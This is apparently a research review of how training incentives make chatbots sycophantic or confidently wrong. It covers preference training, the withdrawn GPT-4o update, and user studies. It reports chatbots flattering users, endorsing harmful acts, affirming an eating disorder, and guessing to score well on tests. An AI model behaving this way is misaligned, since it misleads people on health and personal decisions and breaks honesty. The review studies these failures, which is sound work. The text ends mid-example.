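# How users' understanding of AI incentives affects trust in health and factual advice

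## How chatbots are trained to answer, and what a user would have to work out

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini health and factual questions, including whether a rash needs a doctor, whether two medicines are safe to take together, and whether a news story is true. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Companies use rewards to train these models, and accuracy is only one of the qualities that earn a reward. An answer that agrees with the user, sounds kind or sounds certain can also earn one, sometimes even when it is wrong.

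An incentive here is whatever rewards a chatbot or its maker for one kind of answer over another. Users mostly don't see these incentives. If they understood what earns a chatbot a good score, they might trust it less on some questions and more on others, and they might make better decisions, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Predicting text, then satisfying raters

Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next. After this stage, called pretraining, the model imitates text well but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the next stage, called supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations that each pair a request with a suitable reply.

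Preference training usually follows. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and say which they prefer, so developers pay raters to make many such comparisons. Raters cannot judge every answer a chatbot will ever give. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and in the common Bradley–Terry version the scores relate to choices like this:

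chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point advantage raises an answer's chance to 88%. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from the starting model. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some variants learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model, and some developers use another AI system for part of the rating.

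The comparisons record which answer the rater preferred, but not why, so choosing an answer for its accuracy produces the same data as choosing it for its pleasant tone.

### How a liking for agreement gets into the score

The result is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the early evidence that raters encourage it. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's preference data on 23 features, then checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred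 by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

The researchers also tested 266 misconceptions, comparing persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a harsh test, because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. It shows that endorsing a misconception can score higher than correcting it, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in everyday use.

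A mild preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency to agree in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised version of preference training, the new chance of each answer is proportional to its old chance multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developers push for a high score. In an invented example, the starting model would agree with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons, which gives agreement a score advantage of about 0.41. If all agreeing answers score alike, and all corrections do too, then training with β = 1 raises agreement to 39%, and training with β = 5 raises it to 76%.

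In general, training makes a trait of an answer more common exactly when that trait is correlated with high reward among the starting model's own answers. This applies to confident wording too, if raters tend to prefer it. The effect is small when the starting model already corrects the false belief almost every time, because training then has little agreement with that belief to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches produced more agreement on those prompts and more correction on the rest. Correction therefore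 scored higher more often than not, but a user has no obvious way of telling whether their own question is one where agreement scores higher.

Later work casts doubt on how much raters are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement before counting agreement as a fault. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The gap was slightly smaller on Chatbot Arena, a platform where members of the public vote between answers, and close to zero in data from annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer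 by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned slightly against it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish every stage. Across nine combinations of model and test, sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their level after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Yet when Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers, 88.7% agreed that preference learning is the primary cause. The two results may be compatible, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote a good part of the example conversations used to train the small ones, so raters' tastes may have influenced the small models indirectly. It is reasonable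 to think that a chatbot agrees with users because people rewarded it for agreeing, but this is not yet settled.

### Why a confident guess pays

A chatbot can be confidently wrong even when it isn't agreeing with the user. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen one precise date and not the inconsistency.

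Part of their explanation lies in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should invent answers for at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

The way language models are graded also encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. If two models have identical knowledge, one that always guesses will rank above one that admits uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

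Santosh Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed giving one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative mark for an error. If an error loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, exceeds c/(1 + c). With a one-point penalty, it is worth answering above 50% confidence, and with a three-point penalty, above 75%.

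The 2025 argument is largely mathematical. It shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the false confidence users encounter comes from it. OpenAI, where three of the four authors work, acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but says they set the wrong incentives. The 2026 version in the journal *Nature* emphasizes grading in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

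### Three incentives behind one answer

A model's training objective is the score that developers adjusted its answers to raise, such as a reward score or a test mark. The company that built the model also has a commercial interest in gaining subscribers, frequent use and, increasingly, advertising revenue. Finally, a business that deploys the finished model can give it an instructed objective, such as promoting the business's own products, by adding text that the user never sees. This requires no retraining, and the business can be a different company from the one that built the model.

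Companies choose the data and the tests used in training, so their commercial interests can shape the training objective. Yang and colleagues argue that developers gain from the engagement that sycophantic models attract, while users bear most of the risks. But OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 over its flattery, which suggests that training can also make a chatbot more agreeable than is good for the company.

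Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose that users think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals are set by the organisation deploying it. The comparison fits objectives that a chatbot is instructed to pursue, but it fits the incentive to guess poorly, because nobody profits when a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and their claim that the organisation's goals are rarely aligned with users' well-being is stronger than their evidence for it.

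A user may not be able to tell from a reply how training shaped it. Suppose someone writes, "I've had this cough for a month, it's probably just allergies," and the chatbot replies that allergies are very likely the cause and names an antihistamine. The user can see that the chatbot agreed, sounded sure and mentioned a product. But each of these has an innocent explanation, since allergies may be the most likely cause and the antihistamine may be the standard one.

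An instructed objective is the easiest to spot in an answer because the answer may name a brand, but an impartial adviser might have named the same one. The effects of the training objective show up only across many answers. A user could look for them by asking the question again while stating the opposite hunch, or by repeating the question to see whether the details change. The results might not hold for someone else's account, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The company's commercial interest does not appear in the answer at all, so users have to learn about it from another source.

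### From noticing to deciding

Understanding a chatbot's incentives protects a user from a bad answer only if the user notices the chatbot's behaviour, attributes it to an incentive, trusts it less and decides differently. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A user who hasn't noticed the behaviour can also attribute it to an incentive after reading a warning label.

Sycophancy is hard to notice partly because specialists disagree about what it includes. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found the term applied to giving in to a user on a point of fact, inflated praise, selective framing and withholding criticism. Most of the research is on open agreement with errors that can be checked. Of the experts they surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours qualified. Most counted flattery, but many did not count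 softened feedback or a deferential tone. The disagreement also affects measurement, since one benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another ranks it as the least.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a stricter test with three conditions. The user has to signal a belief, preference or view of themselves, the chatbot has to shift towards it, and the shift has to reduce accuracy or independent reasoning, or prevent a correction that was due. Warmth and genuine agreement count as harmless under this test, which seems right. To apply the last condition, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest adviser would have said something materially different. A user asking about their own cough would struggle to answer that without the medical knowledge they wanted from the chatbot.

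It is also hard to identify why a chatbot is sycophantic. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggest in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that, on factual questions, a sycophantic chatbot gives too much weight to whatever claims appear in the prompt. The usual explanation is that it seeks the user's approval. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions and varied who made them. Four recent models followed a claim from an apparently credible source far more often than one from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user's mistake. Training for approval may still have produced the habit, because the experiments only examined models after training, and the models gave more weight to an unsupported claim from the user than to one from a neutral third party.

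A user who trusts a chatbot because it rarely changes its answer may be trusting one that is slow to accept corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct.

Trust is also different from reliance. Trust here is a user's stated judgement that a chatbot is competent, honest or well-intentioned. Reliance is acting on its answer or changing a belief because of it, and over-reliance is doing so when the answer is wrong. Someone can rate a chatbot as untrustworthy and still follow its advice when nobody else is available to ask. Gulati and Oliver point out that people can trust a chatbot without understanding it accurately, because they take fluent, responsive conversation as a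 sign of competence, and that learning more about how it works might reduce their trust. Lower trust is only useful if it makes users doubt the wrong answers in particular, because a user who distrusts everything a chatbot writes will also reject its good advice.

### What a reassuring answer is worth

The cognitive scientists Kerem Oktar, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths have developed a theory of vigilance towards motivated speakers that can help in judging how far trust should fall. A vigilant listener considers what the speaker knows, what the speaker stands to gain and how much the speaker cares about the listener, and then asks how likely such a speaker would be to make the statement if it were true and if it were false. The more those likelihoods differ, the more the statement should count.

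An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a person has a symptom that is harmless in 70% of cases, says it is probably nothing, and receives a reassuring answer. A fair adviser would reassure such people in 90% of harmless cases and 20% of serious ones. Out of 1,000 people, 700 have the harmless condition and 630 of them are reassured, as are 60 of the 300 with the serious one. By Bayes' rule, reassurance from this adviser would justify 91% confidence (630/690) that the symptom is harmless.

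Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 700 have a harmless condition and 300 have a serious one. An over-agreeable adviser reassures 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, which is 665 and 240 people. Someone who is reassured should therefore be 73% confident (665/905) that their condition is harmless, only three points more than the 70% they started with.

Whether that changes a decision depends on what is at stake. Someone who would see a doctor if the chance of a serious condition were above 20% should stay at home after hearing from the fair adviser, when the chance is 9%, and make an appointment after hearing from the over-agreeable one, when it is 27%. Someone with a threshold of 5% should go in both cases, and someone with a threshold of 30% in neither. So people in an experiment who trust a chatbot less but still do the same thing are not necessarily making a mistake.

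Finding the rates is harder. A user can't work them out just from knowing that an adviser "tends to agree", as a few more invented advisers show.

| Adviser | Reassures when harmless | Reassures when serious | Justified belief that it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 20% | 91% |
| Somewhat agreeable | 95% | 40% | 85% |
| Over-agreeable | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Reassures regardless | 95% | 95% | 70% |

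The phrase describes every adviser in the table except the fair one, but users should discount those advisers' answers by different amounts, anywhere from slightly to completely. A user who thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be the fair adviser or the over-agreeable one should end up at 81%. The rates would also depend on how the user worded the question, because a sycophantic chatbot follows the user's own view. If a user wrote that they feared cancer, for example, the chatbot might confirm that fear.

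## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025 and what users made of it

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By 28 April the company was withdrawing the update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then published two explanations of what had gone wrong. Readers can use them to compare what users could see in ChatGPT's answers with what had changed in its training.

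### How clicks became part of the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller explanation. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer on several measures, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each score shapes how the finished model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, its memory of the user and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

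OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a correction one point above agreement, while the reward based on clicks scores agreement two points above a correction. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the correction still comes out 0.4 points ahead (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they make up 40%, agreement comes out 0.2 points ahead (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). Agreement scores higher once clicks count for more than a third of the total, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the real weights, and the company called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the clicks.

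Feedback clicks are a poor measure of whether health advice is right. Someone told that their cough is probably an allergy can click thumbs-up weeks before finding out whether it was. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter explanation, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The people who click may also differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of early users of ChatGPT's feedback features, found that technical background and frequency of use influenced how people took part.

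### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small number of ordinary users. None of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

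OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. It had also trained the update on those ratings, so a good trial result was likely whether or not the answers had become more accurate. The trial could show that people liked the model, but it wasn't an independent check on whether they had good reason to like it.

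After the release, users complained of extravagant praise. OpenAI said the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported a health example, which the education company DeepLearning.AI retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating both. ChatGPT supplied some. The answer was dangerous, but it is only one reply to a staged request. Without the earlier version's reply to the same request, it is hard to know how much the update contributed.

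On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation. It began restoring the earlier model the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

### What users could infer before the explanation

Regular users had a good chance of noticing the change because they could remember how ChatGPT used to answer, while someone who first tried it that weekend had nothing to compare it with. Because many people complained at once, users could reasonably infer that the company had changed something and that their own wording hadn't caused the flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users had little other evidence of a change.

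The cause was much harder to work out. According to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the commentators Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick had collected examples of the behaviour, along with a change in the system prompt that might have caused it. This was a sensible guess, and OpenAI's own first fix was to the system prompt, but the company later attributed the behaviour to training. An instruction to match the user's tone, a reward based on clicks and a deliberate plan to keep people chatting could all produce the same flattery, so users could not tell from the flattery alone which was responsible.

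OpenAI's first post helped only a little. A careful reader could learn from it that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and had relied too heavily on short-term reactions, but not that it had added a new reward or that its primary reward had lost influence. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user rejected the company's talk of an improved personality and called the behaviour manipulation. That user had clearly noticed the flattery, but could not tell from the answers or the post whether anyone had intended it.

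### How Reddit users test for flattery

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, studied how people discuss sycophancy on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They drew 73 search terms from research papers, because many users describe sycophancy without using the word. The searches returned 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 people between July and December 2025. They read the material for recurring themes, then estimated how common each was by counting words associated with it. The percentages are rough, because a comment can use one of those words for another reason or make the same point without any of them.

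Many users recognised sycophancy from the wording, such as lavish praise for an ordinary question. Others tested for it. One person proposed deliberately weak business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported them all. Another told ChatGPT about an argument in which one person had berated the other. ChatGPT criticised the aggressor, but when the user claimed to be that person, it praised them for being so collected. Some users asked Claude or Gemini the same question, and some reworded it to see whether the answer followed their hints.

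The argument is a fairly strong test because ChatGPT reversed its verdict on the same events, although the user also added a claim to have been calm. Proposing a bad idea works as a test only if the user already knows the idea is bad, and people with a worrying symptom usually don't know the right answer. Comparing chatbots can also mislead, because the more critical one may be wrong.

One user's advice about food allergies shows how a precaution against sycophancy can backfire. The user warned against telling ChatGPT that you feel unwell after eating bananas and asking whether they are an allergen, because it would lean towards blaming an allergy. They recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. That removes the hint but also the symptom, which medical advice should depend on. It would be better to describe the symptom and leave out the suspected cause.

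About 8% of the discussion was about custom prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT less agreeable, such as telling it to act as a critical colleague. Some people switched to another chatbot or stopped using AI for personal matters. One stopped reading the first paragraph of each answer. Skipping the praise saves time, but it doesn't protect users if the chatbot's tendency to agree has also shaped the advice that follows.

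Some users trusted ChatGPT less after noticing its sycophancy. One complained that it told them they were right whenever they pushed back, so they could no longer rely on its judgement. Another lost all motivation for a project after deciding that their confidence in the project had come from flattery. That may have been an overreaction, since an over-agreeable chatbot praises good projects as well as bad ones.

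### The causes they name

Some users blamed the model's people-pleasing on reinforcement learning from human feedback, saying that raters reward answers that support their own views. Others thought the model had picked it up from human writing. Many called it a business decision to keep people engaged and subscribed, and one compared it to the design of social media. One quoted a system prompt instruction to match the user's "vibe". Some blamed users, saying either that a chatbot mirrors whatever they write or that their collective behaviour shapes its replies.

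Several of these ideas are partly right. Users did collectively help shape GPT-4o through their clicks. OpenAI also looked at usage when it evaluated updates, which gives the engagement theory some support. But by OpenAI's account, it mistook popularity for quality rather than setting out to flatter people. OpenAI has the most to lose if people conclude that the flattery was deliberate, so its account can't settle the question of motive.

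The study also cannot show that users worked out these causes from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had published both explanations by 2 May 2025, and the sample dates from July 2025 or later, so users may have learned the cause from OpenAI or the press. Even so, only about 0.05% of the discussion, by the researchers' word count, pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A far larger share was about reducing the behaviour, which users can do without knowing its cause.

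### Why some users value it

By the same rough method, about 10.0% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. People who valued the behaviour often described trauma, isolation or mental illness. One woman at first assumed that ChatGPT was just being agreeable when it supported her. When she later told her therapist that she suspected she was in an abusive relationship, the therapist already had a plan ready. She credited ChatGPT with saving her life and her children's lives.

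Noshin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may serve a therapeutic purpose for vulnerable people, and that developers should adapt it to the context rather than eliminate it. Their examples support warmth more than sycophancy. The therapist's reaction suggests that the woman's suspicion was well founded, and supporting a well-founded suspicion isn't sycophancy. To show that sycophancy helps, a study would have to compare it with equally kind replies that sometimes disagree with the user. In the same discussions, some people felt dependent on ChatGPT's validation, and one said that it worsened their health anxiety by supplying illness statistics without question.

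People choose whether to post on Reddit, and those who never notice sycophancy have no reason to write about it. The sample therefore can't show what share of users notice it, how often those who think they've noticed it are right, or whether noticing it leads to better decisions. The researchers add that Reddit users are more likely than the general population to be young, Western and comfortable with technology. The study is most useful as a list of what some people notice and try. Measuring how often people notice sycophancy would require controlled experiments.

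### What the wider public thinks a chatbot does

Surveys reach people who would never join such a discussion. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI and released the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the answers. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a question, respondents chose as follows:

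| What the chatbot is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the word-guessing answer. Mishra argues that people who picture a chatbot as a database are likely to trust it too much. This is plausible, and they might also have little reason to suspect flattery, since nothing rewards a database for agreeing with them. But he doesn't report testing whether respondents who held this belief trusted chatbots more.

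The word-guessing answer covers only pretraining, so someone could choose it without knowing that agreement can earn a higher score. None of the questions Mishra describes is about what developers reward.

A second survey suggests that people know more about chatbots' mistakes than about how chatbots work. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is "hallucinating", but 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. A tendency to agree with survey statements may explain some of that 74.4%, but not all of it, because 67.6% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and only 8.6% accepted it. Mishra's finding that 51% of the public understood "hallucination" may therefore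 partly reflect an unfamiliar word.

Eom and colleagues came closest to asking about incentives when they asked respondents whether they agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate with the public's best interest. Of the respondents, 28.9% agreed, 41.6% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The published tables include no question about training objectives, so those who disagreed may have been thinking of advertising, political bias, job losses or something else.

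People don't seem to learn much about chatbots by using them more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. Of those who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, about what guessing would produce if each statement had only two answer options.

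Interviews suggest that some people have no clear idea of what chatbots do. In *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, interviewees in the United States and India lacked words for how chatbots produce answers, and spoke of them "thinking" and "reading". Some used these words as shorthand, but for others the words seemed to add to their confusion.

### What developers publish about intended behaviour

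Users can also learn how a model is meant to behave from the descriptions developers publish. OpenAI explicitly discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec and names honesty and transparency among its principles. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks the model not to flatter users or optimise for engagement.

Such a document discloses what a company wants from a model, but not what its training rewarded. The GPT-4o incident shows that the two can differ widely. OpenAI released a sycophantic model even though its published rules discouraged sycophancy. A user who knew the rule that weekend would have had a reason to trust ChatGPT's praise when it was less trustworthy than usual.

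The survey by Eom and colleagues did not ask whether people had heard of these documents, and neither did Searchlight's, as far as Mishra's description shows. The Reddit users who called flattery a deliberate choice either had not seen OpenAI's rule or did not believe it. Some developers also give users practical advice. Noshin and colleagues list Anthropic's suggestions, which include using neutral language, checking other sources, starting a new conversation and talking to someone you trust. A user can follow all of these without understanding why a chatbot tends to agree with them.

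In its second post, OpenAI acknowledged that stating goals is not enough without strong tests of whether its models meet them. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Test results would help users more than the rule does, especially if they showed how often a model agrees with people who are wrong.

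## Experiments on whether users notice an over-agreeable chatbot

Controlled experiments can address questions that the Reddit discussions leave open, because researchers decide which participants get an over-agreeable chatbot. But few researchers ask participants directly whether they noticed anything. Most compare the ratings that different groups give their chatbots. A high rating for the over-agreeable chatbot is ambiguous, since someone who noticed the flattery and enjoyed it could give the same rating as someone who missed it.

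### Advice about users' own conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with people who ask for personal advice. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

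In the first collection, of 3,027 general advice questions, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, because the paper charts the figure as a difference from the human baseline. The models' rate would then be about 87%. The second collection held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

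The human replies to the advice questions came from popular Reddit answers and professional advice columnists, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint of the same title. The comparison is therefore with public advice, which might be less kind than advice from a friend.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that didn't.

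People who received endorsement felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

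Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Trust rose less, by 6–8% for competence and 6–9% for integrity. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, those who thought their adviser more objective were also more influenced by its endorsement, but people may call an adviser objective because it has already persuaded them.

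In that experiment, the researchers also told half the participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI system, without changing the wording. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply was worse, but endorsement changed their judgement of the dispute about as much in both groups. However, the label gave them no reason to suspect a bias towards agreement, so this comparison was a weak test of whether understanding that bias helps. Cheng and colleagues suggest telling users about sycophancy directly, and later experiments added warnings to similar set-ups.

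These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as implicit approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two conditions came from flattery and how much from participants' discomfort at being told they were wrong.

Trusting a chatbot more because it agrees can also be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is correctly 80% sure of being right in a dispute. The user thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, which is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, which is right half the time. A good judge would agree with this user 74% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. Agreement should raise the user's belief that the chatbot is a good judge from 50% to 60%, and disagreement should lower it to 34%. This reasoning doesn't hold if the chatbot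 would have agreed whatever the user had done, but the user can't learn that from one agreeable reply.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. When offered a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because they thought its advice was better, so pointing out the flattery might not change their preference. In the three-week study, people who used sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives.

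### The accurate chatbot that users liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no added instructions, and the other three had hidden ones. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user before gently raising concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version never to say the user was wrong.

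On ordinary test questions, all four versions were about equally accurate. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods, and had a simulated user push repeatedly for a wrong answer. After this pressure, the default version was correct 59.6% of the time, well below the objective version but far above the strongly sycophantic one. When users stated opinions on questions about language research, the default version sided with them 71.7% of the time and the objective version 54.8%, where 50% would be neutral.

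The researchers also recruited 200 people to discuss three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person used only one version of the chatbot, so nobody could compare versions. The table compares the results of the accuracy tests with those of these discussions.

| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after pressure | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | Discussions in which the user's confidence fell |
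|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

Users rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than the other versions. On a five-point scale, it scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Its trust score was 3.73, against 4.26 for the default. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, possibly because the default was already agreeable enough to please people.

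These results don't show that users prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores came from automated tests, while the participants discussed policies on which informed people disagree. The results also don't show that users disliked being contradicted, because the objective version was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of its judgement from that of its tone. An equally independent chatbot with warmer wording might have scored as well as the default.

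Opinions changed about equally often under all four versions, but the objective version was more likely than the default to leave people less confident. The overall test for differences in lost confidence narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It is also hard to say whether losing confidence was good, because opinions about the four-day week can't be scored as right or wrong.

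In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails, scored by an automated grader, did not differ significantly in quality between versions. Flattery therefore did not detectably worsen the emails, but they may have been too easy to write for better feedback to matter.

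### How true examples can mislead

A chatbot can reinforce a mistaken belief without praising the user or saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model what happens when a chatbot chooses examples because they fit the user's guess. They assume that the user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, has no confirmation bias, and errs only in treating the examples as a fair sample.

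Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. They are 60% confident that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and 40% confident that it is "any even numbers", which is correct. One in ten of the sequences allowed by the broader rule go up by two. The user states the narrower guess, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If the user treats this as a random example of the rule, it is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so their confidence in that rule rises from 60% to 94%. A second such example raises it to over 99%.

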